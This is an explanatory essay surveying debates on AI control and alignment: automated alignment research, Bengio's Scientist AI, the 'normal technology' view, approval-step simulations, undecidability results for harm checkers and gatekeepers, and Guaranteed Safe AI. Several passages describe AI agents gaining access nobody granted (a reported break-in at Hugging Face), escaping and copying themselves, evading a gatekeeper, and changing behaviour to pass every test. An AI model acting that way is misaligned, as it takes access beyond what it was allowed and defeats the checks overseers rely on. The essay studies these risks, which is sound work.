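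The weak point is checking the results. Some alignment work can be scored, for example by how often a monitor catches a model trying to cheat, but other work depends on judgement, such as deciding whether an experiment supports a claim about future systems. Leike's team spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise difficult tasks of this second kind and made little progress. He suggests letting AI try many ideas, picking out the interesting results and having models replicate them many times.

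One of his readers objects that replication works in human science because different groups make different mistakes. If ten researchers each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it once in ten billion times. Ten copies of the same model might all miss it 10% of the time, and their agreement would make everyone more confident. The reader adds that every part of research requires judgement, including what to plot and which odd result to mention, so people can't just separate out the doubtful parts and inspect those. Using models from different companies would help a little, but Amodei notes that the whole industry uses similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways.

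Checking also limits how much AI can speed up safety research. If people spend a fifth of a project's time verifying its results, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Research that makes models more capable may not face the same limit, because a better test score is often enough to show that an idea worked. AI could then accelerate both kinds of research and still leave safety further behind. Leike acknowledges that capability may improve too quickly to leave much time to align superintelligence.

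OpenAI's leaders now seem to accept that people should not rely on this process beyond some point. Business Today reports in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* that the company says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement by AI unless it can be done safely, because progress could outrun what people can understand or supervise. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, go further and call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would help keep AI at a level where engineers can check its work. Adopting them would also mean admitting that engineering alone can't yet make every level of capability safe.

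### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, another of the inventors of modern neural networks, wants to change the kind of system engineers have to control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that the danger comes from combining great intelligence with goals and the means to act on them. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. The system would have no goal beyond giving accurate probabilities, and so no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off.

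Scientist AI would also keep track of its uncertainty. Suppose it is acting as a guard when an ordinary AI agent tries to install an update on a hospital's network. It assigns a 97% probability to a theory on which the update is harmless, and 3% to one on which the update has an even chance of disabling the patient monitors. The overall risk is 1.5%. If the hospital has set a limit of 0.1%, the guard blocks the update, whereas a system that considered only the most likely theory would have allowed it.

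This would be a much better guard than another agent that might have aims of its own. But it would still have to predict the results of a more capable agent's plans, and that agent would have a strong reason to choose a plan whose dangers the guard overlooked. Engineers would also need to show that training had produced a system without goals, which raises Hubinger's problem of telling whether a system that behaves well does so for good reasons.

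Giving such a system agency afterwards would not be hard. Someone could ask it which action is most likely to make them rich, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A simple program could do this thousands of times a day. Companies have a strong incentive to build something like it, because customers pay for AI that completes tasks as well as AI that answers questions.

Scientist AI would do less to reduce the danger that concerns Nielsen, because users could still ask it how to cause harm. To prevent that, its operators would have to rely on the same kinds of filters and access rules that OpenAI uses for Astra, and they would also have to rely on nobody else building a version without them.

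## The view that AI has only the power people give it

Bengio would make AI safer by building systems without goals. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, worry less about a system's goals and more about what people allow it to do. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects will spread over decades, and that people can stay in charge of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

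### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. They think it is a mistake to picture intelligence as a single scale on which machines will overtake people. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent.

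Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. But people would lose control only if that capability turned into power. Researchers who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing this, so they try to ensure that a powerful system will not act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop systems from becoming that powerful.

They admit that machines beat people wherever speed decides the outcome, as in chess, but they think few real tasks are like that. In a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic devices make the split-second adjustments while people run the plant. This works if engineers can separate the fast part of a job from the part that needs judgement. Aguirre's slow executive can't separate them, because her staff have to settle two days' worth of questions while she is at lunch.

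Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their case depends heavily on the second prediction, because a system that could talk any employee into handing over a password would not need anyone to decide to trust it. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon far surpasses people. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that there is no reason to put the limit at today's best human performance, and points out that human forecasting has itself improved greatly since the 1980s. It also cites a spoof proof that no machine can be larger than a person, because "size" has no single definition. The lack of a definition makes it hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a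 jumbo jet is clearly larger.

### Why adoption may take decades

A new AI method affects the world only after someone turns it into a product, people choose to use the product, and organisations change how they work. Each step happens at its own pace. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. The gains came once they had rebuilt factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

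Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool for predicting sepsis, from the health-software company Epic, shows the danger of moving faster. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

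Learning is slow in such settings too. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but they took more than two decades because a car that is still learning can kill someone, so each trial could be only slightly bolder than the last. If all dangerous uses of AI spread this gradually, people would encounter failures while the failures were still small enough to survive.

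In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that people need not "fret as much" about how fast capability grows, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. They add that a disappointing model should not persuade anyone of their view, nor should a breakthrough dissuade anyone who holds it. Test scores are therefore weak evidence against their view, much weaker than evidence about what people let AI do.

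### Ordinary ways of staying in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose having a person approve every action an AI system takes, because the person would end up approving everything without looking, or companies that required approval would lose to less careful competitors. They also oppose relying on the model's own judgement for safety. A model asked to write an email to a company's staff often can't distinguish a manager's request from a fraudster's. Email filters and browser warnings can catch the fraud later, whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

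They would rely instead on methods engineers already use. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires, so an agent that books travel cannot read the payroll. Monitors alert a person when something unusual happens, circuit breakers stop the system when it passes a set limit, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work on this kind of supervision, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines.

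Their standard of success is also more modest than Yampolskiy's. They ask whether such methods make accidents less likely, and by that standard they think safety research has already produced plenty of useful ideas. The standard is reasonable for a system that books travel, but it doesn't settle how unlikely an accident has to be when a system's failure could be irreversible.

### Resilience instead of bans

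Some failures will get through, so Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They defend their choice in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson.

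Their main objection to nonproliferation is that it depends on a single barrier. AI has no equivalent of the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. Its basic techniques are public, and by their estimate open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to stop AI from spreading would have to license new models, restrict open weights and perhaps control where researchers could travel. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still make these controls ineffective, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

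Narayanan and Kapoor also think governments tend to restrict too much. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the policy, and encryption later made online banking possible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject every restriction, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

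People who hold this view use computer security as their model of resilience. People dealt with worms and viruses by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving browsers and repairing software faster, rather than by restricting access to computers. Tools that automatically find flaws on a scale no person could match have been free for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. In biology, companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and governments could track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

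Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the early internet was painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major shopping sites, and that AI may again upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Resilience also requires many agencies and companies to act together, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this kind of coordination.

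Resilience worked after the worms, when shops could reopen, but one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin would leave no society to recover. For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so defenders have several later chances to stop an attack. This is a good answer as long as those steps stay difficult. It amounts to nonproliferation of materials instead of software.

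### A simulation of approval steps

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, has tried to show how much ordinary controls could achieve against a superintelligence. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for discoveries. There are 100 ideas that might be worth something, and an agent can test some of them only after confirming others. In the harder versions, 900 useless ideas are mixed in. An agent's intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best available idea instead of choosing at random. If a fraction r of the available ideas would pay off, it picks a good one with probability

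β + (1 − β) × r.

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for a "regular" agent and 0.9 for a "superintelligent" one. If 5% of the ideas are good, the regular agent picks a good one 14.5% of the time and the superintelligent agent 90.5% of the time, about six times as often. As good ideas become rarer, the ratio approaches nine (0.9/0.1) but never exceeds it.

A test takes one unit of time in the digital versions and 100 in the physical ones, where agents have to run real experiments. Luuk then adds approval steps to ten of the ideas that the most other ideas depend on. With these steps, testing one of those ideas takes 20 times as long in the digital version and five times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, that an agent needed to make all the progress it could.

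| Version | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no approval steps | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, ten approval steps | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no approval steps | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, ten approval steps | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The advantage shrinks because some delays are the same for everyone. A builder who needs 10 days is nine times as fast as one who needs 90, but only 2.6 times as fast if both must also wait 40 days for a permit.

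A smaller ratio doesn't guarantee safety, though. In the digital version, approval steps increase the superintelligent agent's lead from about 80 units of time to about 95. Even with these steps, it finishes well before a regular agent that faces none. The steps in the model also only delay the agent and never block it, so their value depends on what people do with the delay.

Luuk's result depends mostly on his assumptions. He describes the approval steps as delays that "no amount of intelligence can bypass", but people who fear superintelligence doubt this. The limit of nine comes from his choice of 0.1 and 0.9. Compared with an agent whose β is 0.009, the superintelligent agent is 54.5 times as fast in the digital version without approval steps and 14.2 times as fast with them. The model also assumes that intelligence never shortens a test, although Luuk grants that better instruments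 might, and that no rival gains by skipping the approval steps.

Luuk's general formula for an agent's impact, IKC + KC + C, builds in a similar conclusion. I is intelligence, K is knowledge, and C is control, meaning the actions the agent is able and permitted to take. If all three are 1, the impact is 3. Halving intelligence lowers it to 2.5, while halving control lowers it to 1.5, because C appears in every term. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device and says the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems.

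He says the argument is weakest in purely digital settings, such as moving money or reconfiguring cloud servers, where an agent can test ideas and act on them before anyone responds. He therefore recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or a second person's approval. He accepts that if a superintelligence could always find a flaw that led to critical systems, controls would be futile and only alignment would be left. He replies that the agent would have to find the flaw, reach it and use it before defenders reacted, and that engineers can make each step harder.

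### Access that nobody granted

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission in July 2026, so the claim that AI has only the power people give it is not literally true. The claim can still be good design advice, but software enforces most permissions, and GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected software. Defenders can use such models to find and repair the same flaws, as Narayanan and Kapoor would urge, but they must do so before attackers find them.

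Their 2025 essay classifies an agent that escapes and copies itself as a misalignment risk, and calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger it discusses. They call a risk "speculative" when the true risk might be zero and research could settle whether it is. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but after it, the first step of such an escape is hard to call speculative.

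The AI Futures Project thinks control will work for a while and then fail. It compares control proposals to everyday computer security, which stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency such as Israel's Mossad. The CIA has good passwords but still checks whether its employees are Russian spies. On this view, controls are valuable because they give people time to solve alignment while AI is close to human level.

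Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also argue that AI could not escape its limits by improving itself, because many of those limits lie outside the system, in laws, institutions and the need for real-world trials. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

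People may also give away too much access willingly. A firm whose agent can spend money without asking will often beat one whose agent must wait for approval, and Luuk expects commercial pressure to weaken approval requirements over time. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that industries from steamboats to meatpacking faced similar competitive pressure until regulators made companies pay for poor safety. They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and now leads. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause both failures.

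A car crash happens in public, and a city can take away a licence the next day, but an AI company can give a model wide access to its own computers without any customer or regulator seeing it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies have some of the strongest reasons to remove approval steps. They expect the dangers of poorly supervised AI to discourage people from giving up too much control. That deterrent is weaker if each transfer of control looks harmless, as in the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

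### How fast people are adopting AI

Both sides cite adoption figures, mostly from 2024 and 2025. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried them on any given day. OpenAI then had GPT-5 select the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose sharply. Users' habits had slowed adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but one product change removed much of that obstacle.

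Estimates of how many doctors use chatbots in their clinical work are hard to reconcile. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two studies must have measured different things. A doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision, so even the higher figure would not show that doctors had handed over control.

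The AI Futures Project argues that the average user of AI matters less than the boldest users. In its scenario, AI companies, governments and armies do most to shape events. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Leike's team relies on Claude for its code, which suggests that AI companies are adopting AI even faster. Other companies' caution may not help if one AI company lets a dangerous model loose, whereas a hospital that lets AI prescribe drugs unchecked mostly endangers its own patients.

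Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In their reply to Thompson, they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Slow adoption therefore supports their forecast about jobs much better than it supports their case on safety, which rests on controls and resilience.

### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The article lists eleven points of agreement. All five accept that alignment is unsolved and that evaluations often miss misaligned behaviour. They think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control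 of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also think rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous.

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* group even agree that AI would stop being a normal technology once it became "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They define this as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* group broadly accepts the normal-technology view until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade.

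At the time of the statement, the median forecasts of Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because they think it would need long experience of the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

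## Whether mathematics rules out control

Narayanan, Kapoor and *AI 2027* agree that nobody has solved alignment yet. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can make a superintelligence permanently safe, and he relies partly on theorems, the oldest from 1936, about what no computer program can do. If those theorems applied to every AI system people might build, more time and better engineering could not help.

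### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that can tell, for any program and any input, which will happen. Running the program gives an answer only if it finishes, since a program still running after a year might finish the next day.

Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. If somebody had written a program that could, the predictor, anyone could use it to write a contrary program. The contrary program would take a program's code, ask the predictor whether that program finishes when given its own code as input, and do the opposite. If the predictor answered "finishes", the contrary program would run for ever, and if it answered "runs for ever", the contrary program would stop. When the contrary program is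 given its own code, the predictor is therefore wrong whichever answer it gives. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the predictor to a library catalogue that is supposed to show whether any book will ever have a sequel. An author can make the catalogue wrong by looking up her own book and doing the opposite of what it predicts.

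In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing the number 7. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Computer scientists call these questions undecidable. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, which anyone can check.

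### From halting to harm

Whether a program harms people is also a property of its behaviour. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) show directly in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can detect such harm in every case. They imagine a checker that can correctly determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people, and then show how to use it to solve the halting problem.

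A perfect harm checker could tell from any program's code whether running it would do harm. It could therefore also be used to find out whether any program T finishes. Someone could write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can affect nothing, and then does something harmful. The new program reaches its harmful step only if T finishes. Without running the new program, they could give its code to the checker. If the checker labels it harmful, T finishes, and if the checker labels it harmless, T runs forever. Turing proved that no program can predict this correctly for every T, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

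This shows that no general procedure can judge every program, but some programs can still be judged. One that prints a single word and stops, for example, is plainly harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. Judging it would then mean judging every program it might run.

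Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied the following month in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accept the theorem but reject this last step. They point out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers could also design an AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. Even a system that could run any program might have no reason to, just as a person could work through any program with pencil and paper but chooses which ones are worth the trouble.

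The reply is right about the logic, though companies are not building AI with that restriction. They sell agents that write and run new programs. But people can limit what a program can access without predicting what it will do. Web browsers run code from strangers, and their designers rely on barriers between that code and the rest of the computer. This works only if the barriers hold, and GPT-6 Astra has already found ways through some of them. CSER's researchers also grant that complex AI may be unpredictable in practice, which they consider a serious source of risk.

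Similar reasoning applies to arguments from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove or disprove some statements. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, combines this with Turing's result to argue that sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But the theorem does not show that the safety of a given system is one of the unprovable statements.

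### Machines that always stop

Melo and colleagues propose in *Scientific Reports* to avoid the halting problem by building AI that is certain to stop. A counter could cut the system off after a fixed number of steps. Many neural networks already perform a fixed number of operations for each answer, but they are no longer certain to stop when engineers run them in a loop, as they do to make an agent. If every run must end, one can in principle check the system by trying every possible input and examining each result.

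That procedure may be useless in practice. An input of only 100 bits, enough for about twelve characters, has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible values. At a billion checks a second, trying them all would take 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears, using a second program, the judge, to replace any output it classed as harmful with a harmless one. The guarantee is then only as good as the judge, and somebody still has to write a program that recognises a harmful plan. They acknowledge that a system that always stops is not necessarily aligned. Such a system could also do damage before it stopped.

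*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, argues that this kind of difficulty is fundamental. It claims that verifying an AI system's safety is "coNP-complete", even if people tolerate a small error. If so, one harmful input is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but nobody knows a fast method that can confirm safety in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

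Yao's result assumes that a guarantee must cover every possible input and that the systems are flexible enough to behave in almost any way. Engineers may be able to choose a system that is easier to check than the worst one. Delivery companies plan routes every day, although the general problem of finding the best route is also thought to have no fast solution. Yao also argues that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. That would matter if developers picked systems at random, but a deliberate choice can land in a set of measure zero. Whole numbers, for example, have measure zero among all the numbers on a line, and anyone can write one down. The argument is harder to dismiss for today's AI, because developers search for a system by training instead of writing it themselves.

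### A gatekeeper with two rulebooks

Suppose an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) gives this gatekeeper two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The paper is an unreviewed preprint from November, and much of it reorganises older theorems, including the reduction from the halting problem to harm.

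If the rule is that a program must never open a safe, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the safe opens. But no rulebook lets the gatekeeper identify every program that obeys. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but have not proved that none exists. Until they do, nobody can certify this program as safe. If the rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer, no rulebook lets the gatekeeper confirm every violation either, because a customer who is still waiting might get an answer later.

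A longer rulebook doesn't remove the gap. Someone can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, it cannot certify this one, because the program would find the certificate and open the safe. The program therefore never opens the safe, so it is safe even though the rulebook cannot certify it. Each new rulebook has an exception like this, only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking code.

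If programs may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can check each one by running it for an hour in a sealed copy of the computer. But Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can be much faster than this and always be right, because a program can compute the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then do the opposite. He tested eight gatekeepers on programs written to defeat them, and only the one that used the whole time limit was right every time.

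He also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, watching 16 missed 2.9%, and watching 32 missed 0.2%. Watching 128 steps missed none, whatever the program's length. The failures the theorem guarantees are therefore rare among random programs but certain among programs designed to cause them. This is reassuring about accidental faults in simple software, but much less so about a superintelligence trying to get past its gatekeeper, because it would have a reason to write the rare program that succeeds.

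Pérez-Acle's result assumes that programs can express any computation and run without a time limit, that the rules concern visible behaviour, and that evidence is required in every case. The gatekeeper can drop the last requirement by refusing any program it can't prove safe. The Linux operating system does this with small programs that people want to add to its core. It rejects some safe programs, but it can keep out the unsafe ones without classifying every program. Rules can also require a program to do something visible, such as recording its plan before it acts, because one observation is enough to confirm that it did.

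### Systems that change themselves

A proof about a system may no longer apply after the system rewrites itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, another unreviewed preprint, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether a system's next change to itself will preserve its safety status. If the rules for making changes can turn at least one safe system into an unsafe one, no procedure can answer this question correctly for every system.

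He uses a related argument against Melo and colleagues. A machine with a fixed, finite design can be checked in principle, but a system that keeps redesigning itself could become any of infinitely many machines, and no procedure can certify all of them in advance. He thinks handing the job to a second AI doesn't help, because a supervisor able to understand everything the first AI might do would have to be just as general. Its own future behaviour would then need certifying too, and adding more supervisors would always leave the last one uncertified.

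The theorem depends on the assumption that the system can change itself without restriction. Gumbau Mezquita makes this part of his definition of general intelligence, but people cannot rewrite their own brains at will, and few would deny that they have general intelligence. He accepts that the theorem need not apply if engineers allow only a small, fixed set of changes. Engineers could also stop the system and check it again after each change, or let it adopt only changes that have been proven safe. All of these restrictions would slow the system's improvement, and requiring proofs would also rule out some harmless changes.

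He also proves that a system can pass every test at every stage and still be unsafe. Suppose testers try inputs 0 to 10 and the system misbehaves only above 10. When they extend the test to 11, the system changes to misbehave only above 11, and so on. The same argument applies to any checker that sees only a finite number of outputs. A checker that reads the code can do better. If a program doubles whole numbers, its code is enough to prove that all of its infinitely many possible answers are even. But nobody can yet read the billions of numbers inside a large neural network that well, so developers still depend heavily on the kind of tests his proof covers.

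### Großmann's broader claim

Großmann (2026), of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, draws on many such results in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, also an unreviewed preprint. He argues that human values do not give AI one fixed target, that nobody can guarantee a system will hit a chosen target in every situation it may encounter, and that a system that did so could still contribute to disaster.

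Großmann's title is stronger than his argument. He grants that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions, and that worst-case theorems do not make every system hard to verify. He considers a general guarantee over open-ended conditions unattainable, so his conclusion depends on whether people need one. He argues against settling for less because rare failures add up when a system acts millions of times, and an AI able to copy itself could spread a single failure widely.

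He also cites a 2026 result by Sarah Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Like the gatekeeper result, this shows that bad cases exist but does not measure how common they are.

Großmann's claim that alignment would not be enough does not depend on computability. He imagines a small group of hackers who would normally give up when they met an unfamiliar computer system. An aligned AI might explain the system's design, help them read its logs and adapt some of their code. Each answer might be acceptable by itself, but together they could make the attack possible. Groups of AI agents can also behave worse than their members. Großmann describes an experiment in which organisations of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but followed ethical principles less well. None of the experiments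 he cites established that the individual agents were fully aligned, so they are stronger evidence that testing agents separately is not enough than that perfectly aligned agents would fail together.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The constructive answer to these theorems is to build only systems that come with a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) names this approach and describes its three components. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave and how its actions affect them. A safety specification states what must or must not happen. A verifier produces a proof, or a comparable quantitative assurance, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. ARIA's planned gatekeeper is an attempt to put this approach into practice.

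Rice's theorem does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe. It only rules out a method that can correctly decide whether every program is safe. Engineers can redesign a system until they find a proof, and refuse to use it if they never do. The main difficulty is making the proof apply to the real world.

Suppose engineers want to prove that a warehouse robot will never be moving when it is within half a metre of a person. The robot travels at 1.5 metres a second and needs 0.6 seconds to react and stop, during which it covers about half a metre. The world model assumes that people move at no more than 2 metres a second, so a person could cover another 1.2 metres in that time. Under that assumption, the robot will always meet the specification if it starts to stop whenever someone comes within 2.3 metres. But a worker who runs towards it at 5 metres a second covers 3 metres in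 0.6 seconds, so she reaches the robot while it is still moving. The proof is valid, but the robot still violates the specification because the model's assumption about how fast people move was wrong.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates this problem. A model need not describe everything, and it should err on the side of caution where possible. The engineers could assume that people may move at 10 metres a second, which is faster than almost anyone can run. The robot would then have to stop whenever someone came within about 7 metres, so it would hardly ever move in a busy warehouse.

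Großmann objects that an accurate enough world model is a strong assumption in an open, changing environment. His objection matters more as the system gains power. A model of a warehouse can leave out the stock market, but a model for an AI that manages investments has to include it, along with how people and other AI systems would respond. A superintelligence might also know of physical effects or human weaknesses that the model leaves out. If the verifier calculated a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, but there was a 1% chance that the model had missed something that would cause one, the real risk would be about 1%.

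Proofs can still remove whole classes of error, and they are most useful for parts of a system that engineers understand well. A proof that an agent cannot get past a software barrier needs a model of the computer, which is much easier to write than a model of society. But the model must cover every route around the barrier, including the people who can open it.

### How much error people can accept

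Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people judging whether a machine is harmful will have to accept some chance of error, though that chance could be as small as they liked. They observe that nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone won't lead to the launch of nuclear missiles. People use their phones anyway, because they are confident for all practical purposes that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot settle the question.

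The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure can cause. An AI system that carries out ten million tasks a day and fails in one out of a billion will fail between three and four times a year on average. That would be excellent if each failure meant a wrong invoice, but if each could cause a catastrophe, keeping the risk below one in a million a year would require a failure rate of about one in 3.65 quadrillion tasks. Testing could not establish such a rate. Even if every test were independent and none failed, testers running ten million a day would need about three million years to be 95% confident of it.

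Engineers can make the target easier to meet by changing the system. If only 100 of the daily tasks had access to anything that could cause a catastrophe, the required rate for those tasks would ease to about one in 36.5 billion. Engineers could then concentrate proofs, human review and physical barriers on those tasks. These measures don't require solving the halting problem, but they must hold against a system that may be looking for a way around them.

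Caution also means giving up some useful systems. Pérez-Acle tested a very simple list of approved designs on small artificial machines, all of which he could classify exactly as safe or unsafe. The list never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five. A better list would exclude fewer safe machines, and these machines are far simpler than any AI system, so the figures are weak evidence of how much real developers would lose. Yao thinks developers must limit capability, accept a risk they cannot rule out, or find a kind of safety that does not depend on checking behaviour against a specification. The theorems do not determine how much capability is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk, and developers who profit from the capability may choose differently from people who share only the risk.

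## Whether dangerous technologies become safer with time

The theorems cannot show how much risk a real AI system poses, so both sides also appeal to experience with other technologies. Commercial flight became far safer over half a century, and optimists hope AI will do the same. But the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them.

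Perrow developed the idea after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. According to Ohio University's *Book Review* of his work, the accident began when pumps that helped carry heat away from the reactor stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked through a seal. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, but showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators followed their training and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which made matters worse, and over half of the core melted.

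In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article, Perrow writes that the staff could easily have handled any one of the four failures alone. He calls a system interactively complex if separate failures can combine in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot quickly understand. A plant with 1,000 parts that might fail has about 41 billion possible sets of four failures, so nobody can rehearse them all. A system is tightly coupled if it has so little slack and time to pause that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Perrow placed technologies on a grid according to these two properties.

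| | Linear (failures follow a visible sequence) | Complex (failures interact unexpectedly) |
|---|---|---|
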